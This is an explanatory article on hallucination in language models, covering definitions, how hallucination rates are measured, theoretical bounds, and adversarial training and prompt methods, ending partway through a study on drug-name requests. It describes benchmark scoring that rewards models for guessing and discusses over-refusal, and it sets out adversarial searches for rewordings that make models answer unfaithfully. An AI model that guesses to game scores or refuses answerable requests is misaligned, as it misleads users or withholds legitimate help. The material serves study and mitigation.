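# Adversarial training and prompt refinement against hallucination in language models

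## What is a hallucination, and why do language models produce them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to follow instructions and answer questions (post-training). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their text is fluent even when it is wrong. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as sound even though it is false or unsupported by the model's source material.

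In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year, and none got either right.

Definitions of hallucination differ slightly. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that the model must give the untrue answer confidently. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes content without a reliable grounding. This broader definition matters in practice because people often ask a model to answer from a given document alone. A sentence with no basis in that document is then a fault even if it is true.

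### Factuality errors and faithfulness errors

A factuality error is a statement that contradicts real-world facts, while a faithfulness error is a statement that the text given to the model does not support, whether or not it is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) makes the same distinction between absolute correctness and adherence to the input.

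Suppose a doctor sees a patient with an ear infection, and a model summarises the transcript for the medical record. Nobody in the consultation mentions smoking, but the summary includes the sentence "The patient has never smoked." This is a faithfulness error because the model had no grounds for the sentence, even though it may well be true. A later reader cannot tell it apart from what the patient really said. Now suppose the doctor misspoke and told her that amoxicillin is not a penicillin, and the summary repeats this as a fact. The summary is faithful to the transcript, but it contains a factuality error because amoxicillin is a penicillin. That error is dangerous for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

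A checker who compares the summary only with the transcript will catch the sentence about smoking but miss the one about amoxicillin, and a checker who has only a pharmacology textbook will do the reverse. Some sentences fail both checks, such as "no known allergies" for a patient who has an allergy and said so.

Many papers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Gumaan (2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if it adds something that the source does not contain and that nobody can verify. Kalai and colleagues, however, use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses. The task matters too, because, as Gumaan points out, an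 addition that spoils a translation may be welcome in fiction.

A citation needs two checks, whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim, because a model can cite a real paper for details that the paper does not contain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test called HalluHard, which applies both checks in that order.

### False premises and abstention

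Some prompts assume something untrue or invented. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...". No list of names can complete that sentence truthfully, so the right response is to dispute the premise. A model that continues text in the style of its training data is unlikely to do this because, as Kalai and Vempala note, writers seldom interrupt an ordinary document to admit that they have no idea.

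A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Abstention is not hallucination, but a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful, as Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. The opposite fault to hallucination is over-refusal, in which a model declines or disputes a legitimate request that it could have answered.

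### What a hallucination rate measures

When a model is allowed to abstain, each question has three possible outcomes, and "hallucination rate" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20.

| The 20 wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| answers given | 20 / 80 | 25% |
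| questions not answered correctly | 20 / 40 | 50% |

All of these figures are correct. An operator can use the 20% to estimate how often users will get a false answer, and a user can use the 25% to judge how far to trust an answer the model has given. The 50% measures how often the model gave a false answer instead of declining when it did not give the right one.

The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 8 wrongly, and declines 2. It gives false answers to 8% of all questions, a much lower rate than the first model's. But of the 10 questions it did not answer correctly, it got 8 wrong, a rate of 80% compared with the first model's 50%.

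Published comparisons sometimes mix up rates that have different denominators. The website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 86% makes sense only as a share of the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which works out to about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions. It cannot be a share of all questions, because the two figures add up to 143%, or a share of the answers given, because then at most 14% of the questions would have correct answers. The site nevertheless divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

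The hallucination rate also depends on what you count. If a model writes a biography with 20 claims and one is false, the rate is 100% if you count responses and 5% if you count claims. The rate depends on the inputs too. Gumaan defines the hallucination risk as the probability of a hallucination on a random input from a given distribution, so the same model has different risks on familiar and obscure questions.

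### How next-word training leads to guessing

Hallucinations come partly from false statements in the training data. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) points to the forum threads, conspiracy videos and personal blogs that the data includes alongside academic sources. But Kalai and Vempala prove that certain models would hallucinate even if every training document were true.

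Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. A model can learn from examples that 572 is smaller than 120,523 because the examples follow a pattern, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday, or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, from other people's birthdays and lunches.

The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the pieces of information in a model's text. If the model is calibrated, information that it generates with a given probability appears about that often in real writing.

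1. However large the training data, some arbitrary facts are missing from it, and new text will go on mentioning such facts. A method that goes back to Alan Turing, the Good–Turing estimate, measures how often. It takes the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once as an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be something new.
2. A calibrated model therefore has to leave about that much probability for statements it has not met.
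3. Nothing in the training data separates the true statements among these from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one.
4. So when the same model generates text, nearly all the probability that it reserved for unseen statements goes to false ones.

In its simplest form the result is a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

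hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and each fact has very many false alternatives. The bound also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

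The 2025 paper extends the argument to models that receive questions and may say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this by counting a statement as valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus corrections like those above. Where the data contain no pattern, sorting is little better than guessing, so the model's own statements are mostly wrong.

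Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because it lowers a measure of how badly the model predicts real text. If the model systematically gave its more probable statements too much or too little weight, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, so most of that imbalance should be gone by the end of pretraining. Measurements on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, agree with this, at least on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

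The theory covers fewer hallucinations than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that occur several times in the training data, and they count the titles of books and articles among these. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal cases that did not exist. For such errors they suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data. They also see no clear statistical argument for outputs that are unfaithful to a supplied text, since one could in principle check each output against the text and discard the failures. The bound therefore explains factuality errors about obscure matters, but not the sentence about smoking in the consultation summary.

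Some mistakes happen because the model is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes words in chunks rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

### How tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when pretraining has left it able only to guess. It does reduce errors somewhat, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

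Their explanation is based on how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better policy however small *p* is. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, told IBM that this is like a school exam, where a wild guess might be lucky but a blank guarantees a zero.

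Suppose the model in the 100-question example guesses at the 20 questions it had declined, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time. It should gain 2 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise from 60% to 62%, moving it up the leaderboard, while its false answers would rise from 20 to 38. Something similar happened with two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to IBM, o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

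Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They propose that tests include an explicit penalty for wrong answers, so that a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above a stated level. A later version appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

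The arithmetic of scoring is indisputable, but the claim that scoring explains what models do is an inference, because it assumes that developers shape their models to do well on these tests. That is plausible, given how much attention leaderboards get, but the 2025 paper supports it with a count of benchmarks rather than an experiment that retrained a model under different scoring.

In post-training, developers also adjust models according to human ratings. Duke University Libraries argues that this makes models overconfident because people reward agreeable, affirming answers. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) recounts a finding by the AI company Anthropic that in one model, a circuit leading to "I don't know" was on by default and a signal for familiar names switched it off. When a name was familiar but the model lacked the answer, the signal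 could still fire, and the model made something up.

### What the impossibility proofs show

Some researchers argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and a computable function *f* (one that a computer could calculate) gives that answer. A model is another computable function, which its developers train on more and more examples of *f*. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one question differently from *f*.

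The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. It lists all the models, at all stages of their training, as the rows of an infinite table, and all possible questions as the columns. It then defines the correct answers, *f*, along the diagonal, so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once.

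If the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that row, every model is wrong infinitely often. Since a single model forms a list by itself, the result applies to any computable model, whatever its design, training data or prompt. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by prompting alone. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) mentions a related proof by Banerjee and others, which builds a concrete case from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

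The proof establishes little about a chatbot that answers questions on medicine or tax. It shows that for any model, one can construct a set of correct answers that deliberately contradicts the model's own. It does not estimate how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask. Even infinitely many failures can be a vanishing share of all questions, which is the objection in the title of the 2025 reply. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems that a model is computationally able to solve, and most everyday factual questions are of that sort. Their main theorem also does not cover a model that draws on outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine.

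The proof also defines hallucination very broadly. Any departure from *f* counts. Taken literally, this makes "I don't know" a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. The theorem rules out a model that is right about everything, but not one that never states a falsehood, and Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give the less extreme example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning those straight from pretraining, and that a model that avoids errors must give up calibration.

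Abstention reduces coverage, the share of requests that a system answers. The database with a calculator avoids falsehoods by declining almost everything people want from a chatbot. Milder forms of abstention also reduce coverage, but by less. If the model with 60 right and 20 wrong answers out of 100 questions became more cautious and declined 20 more, it might drop 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Its false answers would fall from 20 to 8, and its coverage from 80% to 60%.

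Two common remedies aim to lower the hallucination rate. Adversarial training changes the model by training it on inputs chosen to make it fail, each paired with the response it should have given. Prompt refinement changes the instructions or the wording of the request, but not the model. A third approach limits the errors that remain after any remedy to a rate that the people responsible for the application are willing to accept.

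## How does adversarial training work against hallucination?

Adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, for example as "cat" or "lorry". Researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They then began to search for such changes during training and to train the classifier on the altered pictures with the correct labels.

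### The min-max objective

Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into one formula:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

- *x* is a picture and *y* is its correct label.
- *θ* stands for the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *δ* is a change to the picture, and *S* is the set of changes that are too small to matter. *S* might contain, for example, every change that moves no pixel by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.
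- *L* is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label.
- E is the average over all the pictures and labels that the classifier might meet.

The inner part of the formula (max) first finds the change in *S* that raises the classifier's loss the most at its current weights. The outer part (min) then adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 95% for a photo of a cat, but only 30% after the worst change in *S*. Ordinary training would adjust the weights very little for this photo, while adversarial training would adjust them to raise the 30%.

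Finding the exact worst change is impractical in a large network, so a program approximates it using the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and, if a step leads outside *S*, moves back to the nearest permitted picture. The program then adjusts the weights and starts again, because a change that caused an error under the old weights may be harmless under the new ones.

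### What changes when the input is text

The formula for pictures keeps *y* fixed because a cat with slightly different pixels is still a cat. But a small change to text can change the right answer.

| Question | Relation to the original | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | original | 1911 |
| In what year did the chemistry Nobel go to Marie Curie? | paraphrase | 1911 |
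| When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature? | false premise | She never won it. |
| When did Marie Curie first hear of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | no known answer | I don't know. |

The paraphrase changes most of the wording but has the same answer. The question about literature differs by only one word, yet the right response to it is a correction instead of a date. So for text, *S* cannot simply be the set of small edits.

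The formula applies unchanged to paraphrases. The inner search runs over questions that mean the same as *x*, and *y* stays the same. For false premises, the trainers have to supply a new *y*, either a correction or an abstention. Keeping "1911" as the answer to the question about literature would teach the model to hallucinate, and pairing the paraphrase with "I don't know" would teach it to over-refuse.

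Text also differs from pictures because words are discrete, so a program can't change a word by 1% the way it can make a pixel 1% brighter. But a language model first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program can change these numbers slightly, just as it does with pixels. *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the fast gradient method. The altered numbers may not correspond to any real words, though, so nobody can read the result to check whether it still means the same. The alternative is to search among real sentences.

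### From a failing input to a retrained model

Adversarial training starts with finding inputs on which the model fails. People can write them by hand, as researchers have done with illogical requests about drugs. This is slow, but it lets an expert choose mistakes that matter in practice. A program can also generate inputs in bulk, for example by inserting the names of nonexistent companies into real questions about annual reports.

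Generated inputs are easy to produce, but they may not be hard enough. Park, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning*, asked GPT-4 to write questions that would mislead LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. These questions did not clearly lower LLaVA's scores, but misleading questions found by an automatic search did.

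A search can also look for rewordings with the same meaning. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, do this for models that answer from a supplied text. Given a question *q* and a text *c*, they look for

*q*\* = the question *q′* in *A*(*q*) with the highest *H*(*q′*, *c*)

Here *A*(*q*) is the set of questions that mean the same as *q*, and *H* measures how far, on average, the model's answers to *q′* depart from the text. Two questions count as equivalent only if a separate language model judges that each entails the other. Checking entailment in only one direction would let through questions that are narrower or broader than the original.

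The search runs in a loop. A program proposes rewordings, filters out those that change the meaning, sends the rest to the model and scores the answers. The next round starts from the rewording that produced the worst answer. If the program has access to the model's weights, it can use gradients to choose promising changes. With a commercial model, it may have only the answers to work with. Some methods try thousands of word swaps, too many for the full equivalence check, so they use a similarity measure that takes less compute during the search and apply the full check at the end.

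The trainers then write the response the model should have given. They can reuse the original answer if the prompt is a reworded question, but if it contains a false premise, they have to decide what the model can soundly claim. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give the example of a request to summarise the 2025 annual report of the "Bank of X". Before adversarial training, the model makes up a plausible summary. Afterwards, it replies that it cannot find the report because the bank "is a fictional institution". The example is only an illustration, and Pesaranghader and Li report no experiment behind it.

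The reply in their example is also riskier than it looks. A model may have good reason to say it knows of no such bank, but the bank could have opened after the model's training data ended. Training a model to call every unfamiliar institution fictional replaces one kind of false statement with another. "I have no record of this bank" is a safer response to train on.

Next, the trainers mix the new pairs with ordinary data. A model that saw only trick questions in training could do well by disputing every question. It also needs sound questions that it should simply answer, preferably ones that resemble the trick questions, such as a request to summarise a real bank's report when the report is supplied. Sheng and colleagues give the original and altered examples equal weight:

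total loss = ½ × (loss on the original example + loss on the altered example)

Training then adjusts the weights to make the right responses more probable. Next, the trainers search for failures again in the updated model. The min-max formula includes this repetition because its inner maximum always refers to the current weights. With real sentences, each new search requires many more calls to the model. Trainers can avoid these repeated searches by preparing all the misleading examples in advance, as Park and colleagues did, but may then miss weaknesses that training has left or created.

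### Testing without training

Adversarial testing measures how a model behaves on difficult inputs, but it does not use the failures it finds to update the model's weights. For example, some studies plant invented details in clinical cases to see whether a model repeats them. Sharma and colleagues also do adversarial testing and leave adversarial training to future research.

They tested five open and five commercial models on three sets of questions, each with a text to answer from. One of the commercial models was OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini. The figures below come from a search that had access only to the model's answers. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered faithfully in their original wording.

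| Test set | Faithful answers, original wording | Faithful answers lost after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2 (general topics) | 100% | 24% |
| FailSafeQA (long financial documents) | 94% | 25% |
| FaithEval (texts that contradict common knowledge) | 72% | 70% |

These are worst-case figures because the search tries many wordings and keeps one that works badly, whereas a user normally types a single wording. So the 24% does not mean that a quarter of ordinary paraphrases will produce an unfaithful answer.

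These figures also include failures that are not hallucinations. About 23% of the successful attacks on commercial models involved an abstention, which here includes hedging. For open models, the share was between 33% and 56%, depending on the search method. It was high partly because several of the searches aimed to make the model reply "Unable to answer". Such a reply is over-refusal when the text contains the answer.

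FaithEval needs separate treatment because its texts are deliberately false. A model that states the truth instead of following the text makes a faithfulness error but not a factuality error.

The measurements also rely on a language model as judge. To check it, two people rated 150 examples. They agreed strongly with the judge on whether an answer was hallucinated (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 and 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed with it less on whether two questions meant the same thing (0.64 and 0.68), so some of the supposed paraphrases may have changed the question. The study also concentrated on smaller models that do not reason at length before answering, so it doesn't show how the largest current models would do.

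### Training on noisy documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and the model uses them to write its answer. This helps only if the documents are good. Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on bad documents in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*.

They distinguished three kinds of noise: passages on the right topic that lack the answer, passages about something else, and passages that contain a wrong answer. During training, their method compared the model's loss under each kind and concentrated on the one that currently produced the highest loss. This is a min-max procedure whose inner search compares only a few options. The right answer stays the same whatever the noise, as it does with a paraphrase. The model also had to learn to recognise which kind of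 noise it was given.

Fang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. They reported that its answers matched the reference answers more often under every kind of noise they tested.

This kind of training involves a choice between factuality and faithfulness. A model trained to give the true answer when a document contains a wrong one learns to override its source. On FaithEval, this would count as an error because the correct response is to follow the text. Trainers therefore have to decide in advance whether the model should follow the documents it is given in the intended application.

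### Training on misleading conversations about images

Park and colleagues studied a different source of error, the earlier part of a conversation. In one of their examples, an earlier exchange about a picture contains the word "red". When the user later asks what colour a person's hair is, LLaVA wrongly answers "red". Without the earlier exchange, it answers correctly.

To see why, they used gradients to estimate how much of the influence on each answer came from the earlier conversation rather than the picture. The conversation's share averaged 37% when LLaVA hallucinated and 19% when it did not.

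They then built training examples in three steps:

1. A second image-reading model wrote natural-sounding questions about a picture. A search program varied its instructions at random and kept the variations that pushed the first model's later answer further from the correct one.
2. The trainers placed these exchanges in front of ordinary questions from LLaVA's training data, together with general and irrelevant exchanges.
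3. They trained the model to answer the ordinary questions correctly, but left its answers in the misleading exchanges out of the loss.

The omission in the last step, called masking, is essential because some of the answers in the added exchanges are poor, and without masking the model learns to reproduce them. The original LLaVA got 48.8% right on IconQA, a test with questions about diagrams. Adversarial training lowered this to 47.2% with masking and to 32.8% without it, even when no misleading exchange came first.

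The main experiment compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 with its retrained version, which is the same size, on three tests of answering questions about pictures and three of captioning them. The table gives the average fall in score, relative to the score with no earlier conversation.

| Earlier conversation | Questions: original | Questions: retrained | Captions: original | Captions: retrained |
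|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Irrelevant | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Chosen to mislead | 13.1% | 5.4% | 21.0% | 1.4% |

Nearly all the benefit is in the last row. Irrelevant conversation did little harm to begin with, and training barely changed that.

The results also look better than they should because the misleading training examples came from five of the six datasets used for testing. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe the test as zero-shot, meaning that the model has had no training for the task. Even with no earlier conversation, the retrained model's score on one caption test, NoCaps, rose from 42.1 to 53.3, which suggests that extra practice on similar material helped. The sixth dataset, WHOOPS, contains odd or impossible scenes and supplied no misleading training examples. The drop in performance on WHOOPS after misleading conversations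 shrank from about 12% to about 1%. This is the best evidence that the model learned something general about conversations, although the misleading questions still came from the same kind of search as the training examples.

These experiments date from 2024, and both LLaVA-v1.5 and Llama 2 are now several generations old. The results show that the method can work, but they provide little information about the error rates of current models.

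### A weakened model as a contrast

Sheng and colleagues leave the main model unchanged and train a second one to hallucinate. When the system writes an answer, it compares the two models and avoids words that the hallucinating model favours. This is contrastive decoding, decoding being the step in which a system chooses each next piece of text. Each candidate gets the score

log(probability in the main model) − *λ* × log(probability in the weakened model)

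where *λ* sets the strength of the contrast.

In one of their examples, the question is when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built. The right answer is 1995 and a common wrong answer is 1986, so the choice depends on the digit after "19". With invented figures, the main model might give "8" a probability of 50% and "9" 40%, while the weakened model gives them 70% and 10%. With *λ* = 1, ranking by the score is the same as ranking by the main model's probability divided by the weakened model's. This ratio is about 0.7 (0.5/0.7) for "8" and 4 (0.4/0.1) for "9", so the system picks "9" instead of "8".

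The ratio can also be large for an absurd word if the weakened model gives it an even lower probability than the main model does. The system therefore considers only words whose probability in the main model is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's probability.

Earlier researchers had used a model fine-tuned on hallucinated answers as the contrast, and Sheng and colleagues added adversarial training. For each training example, their method shifts the input's embedding in the direction that makes the hallucinated answer less likely, then trains the model to make that answer likely again. The min-max formula is the same as for pictures, except that *y* is now a false answer. This is meant to make the model hallucinate in more varied ways, including subtle ones, so that it provides a better contrast for the main model.

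The main model was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and the weakened model was trained on HaluEval, a collection of 35,000 hallucinated responses. The middle column below shows the contrast without adversarial training, so the difference between the last two columns is what adversarial training added.

| Test | Main model alone | With ordinary weakened model | With adversarially trained weakened model |
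|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answer ranked first | 37.6 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | 54.6 | 69.1 | 74.4 |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 66.1 | 68.6 | 78.8 |
| FACTOR, news | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| TriviaQA, exact matches | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Natural Questions, exact matches | 23.5 | 26.2 | 26.6 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the true continuation of a text than to false ones. The adversarial part added only 0.3 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test factual knowledge. This fits the method's purpose, since a contrast can push a model away from a tempting falsehood but cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

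The large gain on the expert questions is fragile, because that test has only 236 items and 10 points is about 24 questions. Sheng and colleagues tried four selections of training material and three nudge sizes, and reported the best result for each test. When the weakened model was trained on hallucinated summaries, the best score on the expert questions was 66.1, the same as the main model alone. For the version without the adversarial part, they could also choose the best training material, but there was no nudge size to tune.

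Another comparison supports the adversarial method more clearly. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the chosen nudges with random ones, the first TruthfulQA score fell to 38.3, almost back to the main model's starting score. Random noise made the contrast worse, so the direction of the nudge matters.

The gains held for larger versions of Llama 2. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the first TruthfulQA score rose from 37.7 to 51.0 with the ordinary contrast and to 54.7 with the adversarial one. The score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, stayed at 47.2%.

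In most of these tests, the model ranks or completes given answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to write its own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, the adversarial part raised the share of truthful answers from 62.9% to 68.1%, which still left an error rate of about 32%. The model declined about 23% of the questions with or without the adversarial part. An older form of contrastive decoding scored higher, at 70.2%, but with it the model declined 30% of the questions, and the scoring program often counted refusals as fully true.

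### A network that corrects internal activations

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, also leave the main model's weights unchanged. They add a small network that changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their method is meant for cases in which the model holds the right answer but fails to produce it.

They first record the model's activations for a question alone, then for the same question with the correct answer in the prompt. For each layer, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. They pick the layer where the probe does this best, because they think the difference between error and truth is greatest there.

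Next they train two networks against each other. The corrector takes the activations for the bare question and turns them into something like the activations for the question with its answer. The discriminator learns to distinguish the corrector's output from the real thing. The corrector minimises

loss = adversarial loss + *λ* × squared distance from the target activations

The adversarial loss falls as the corrector's output becomes harder to distinguish from the target. The squared distance keeps each correction close to its own target. In use, the corrector works at the chosen layer, and the prompt no longer contains the answer.

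In ARREST, "adversarial" means that two networks compete during training, which differs from its meaning in the work on pictures. ARREST shares the mathematics of opposing goals with adversarial training, but it does not train on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen because the model fails on them.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested three small open models on four sets of questions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the model alone, for the best of five other methods, and for ARREST.

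| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 13.8 / 45.4 / 47.0 | 12.6 / 46.2 / 46.7 | 15.1 / 20.4 / 21.6 | 3.5 / 16.9 / 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.0 / 27.8 / 26.9 | 10.1 / 44.2 / 49.2 | 13.3 / 18.3 / 19.7 | 10.5 / 18.7 / 22.4 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 24.1 / 34.6 / 40.4 | 15.0 / 29.3 / 35.6 | 14.4 / 27.5 / 28.3 | 16.4 / 28.8 / 42.9 |

ARREST came first in 11 of the 12 cases. Its gains over the unaided models were often large, but other methods achieved much of the same improvement. In six of the 11 cases, ARREST led the next-best method by less than two points. Its clearest success was with Vicuna on TyDiQA, where it led by 14 points. The table compares complete systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from training the two networks against each other and how much from the squared distance.

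The percentages also depend on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how similar an answer is to a reference answer. BLEURT can give a low score to a correct answer in unusual wording and a high score to a wrong answer that resembles the reference. Dasgupta and colleagues used cross-validation, training the corrector on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest, so it had already trained on questions of the same kind as those in the test.

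Even at the best figure in the table, 49.2%, about half the answers are wrong by this measure. ARREST did correct Llama 2's answer to "How does drinking coffee affect your growth?", a question with a false premise. Llama 2 by itself made up a link between alertness and growth, but with ARREST it answered that coffee does not affect growth. That fact probably appeared many times in the model's training data. If the question were about a stranger's birthday that never appeared there, the corrector would have no right answer to recover.

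## Does adversarial training hold up on new cases, and what does it cost?

Many of the tests described so far resembled the training data, so a retrained model could easily do well on them. A harder test uses subjects that the training examples did not cover. It should also include legitimate requests, to check whether the model has simply learnt to refuse more. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) did both with requests about drugs.

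### Two names for one drug

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so nobody can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. Chen and colleagues chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, that each have one generic name and one brand name. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter warning people that a drug had new side effects and telling them to take another instead, when both names referred to the same drug. The team had previously found that these models could match the two names almost perfectly, so a false letter can't be explained by a model not knowing that the drugs were the same.

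The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3. They first sent the plain request, then tried adding permission to reject it, a hint to recall how the two names are related, or both.

| Model | Rejected, plain request | Rejected, with permission and hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 (94%) |
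| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Llama 3, 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Llama 3, 8B | 3 of 50 | 33 of 50 (66%), without the right reason |

Permission alone raised GPT-4's rejections to 32 and GPT-4o's to 31, but made little difference to the Llama models. Euronews (2025) reported that, with both additions, "GPT models" rejected 94% of the misleading requests, but that figure leaves out GPT-4o-mini, which rejected 62%.

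The paper's methods section describes the hint as a request to recall the relationship between the names, but its discussion section says the researchers told the model that both names refer to the same drug. In the second version, the prompt supplies the fact that the model should have used. Either way, as Chen and colleagues point out, the person writing the prompt has to foresee which fact each request will depend on, and nobody can do that for every request.

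### Fine-tuning on 300 examples

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can make the hints unnecessary. Chen and colleagues paired the plain requests with the responses that GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave when the requests included both additions. Using 50 drugs, two directions (generic to brand and brand to generic) and three models produced 300 pairs. They then trained GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama model to give such responses to the plain requests. This is a single round of adversarial training, since they did not search for new failures afterwards.

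The new test subjects were cancer drugs that were not in the training set, performers, writers and their pseudonyms, and places with two names. On 100 plain requests about cancer drugs, the results were:

| Model | Rejected before | Rejected after | Right reason before | Right reason after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 5% | 79% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 30% | 99% | 0% | 70% |

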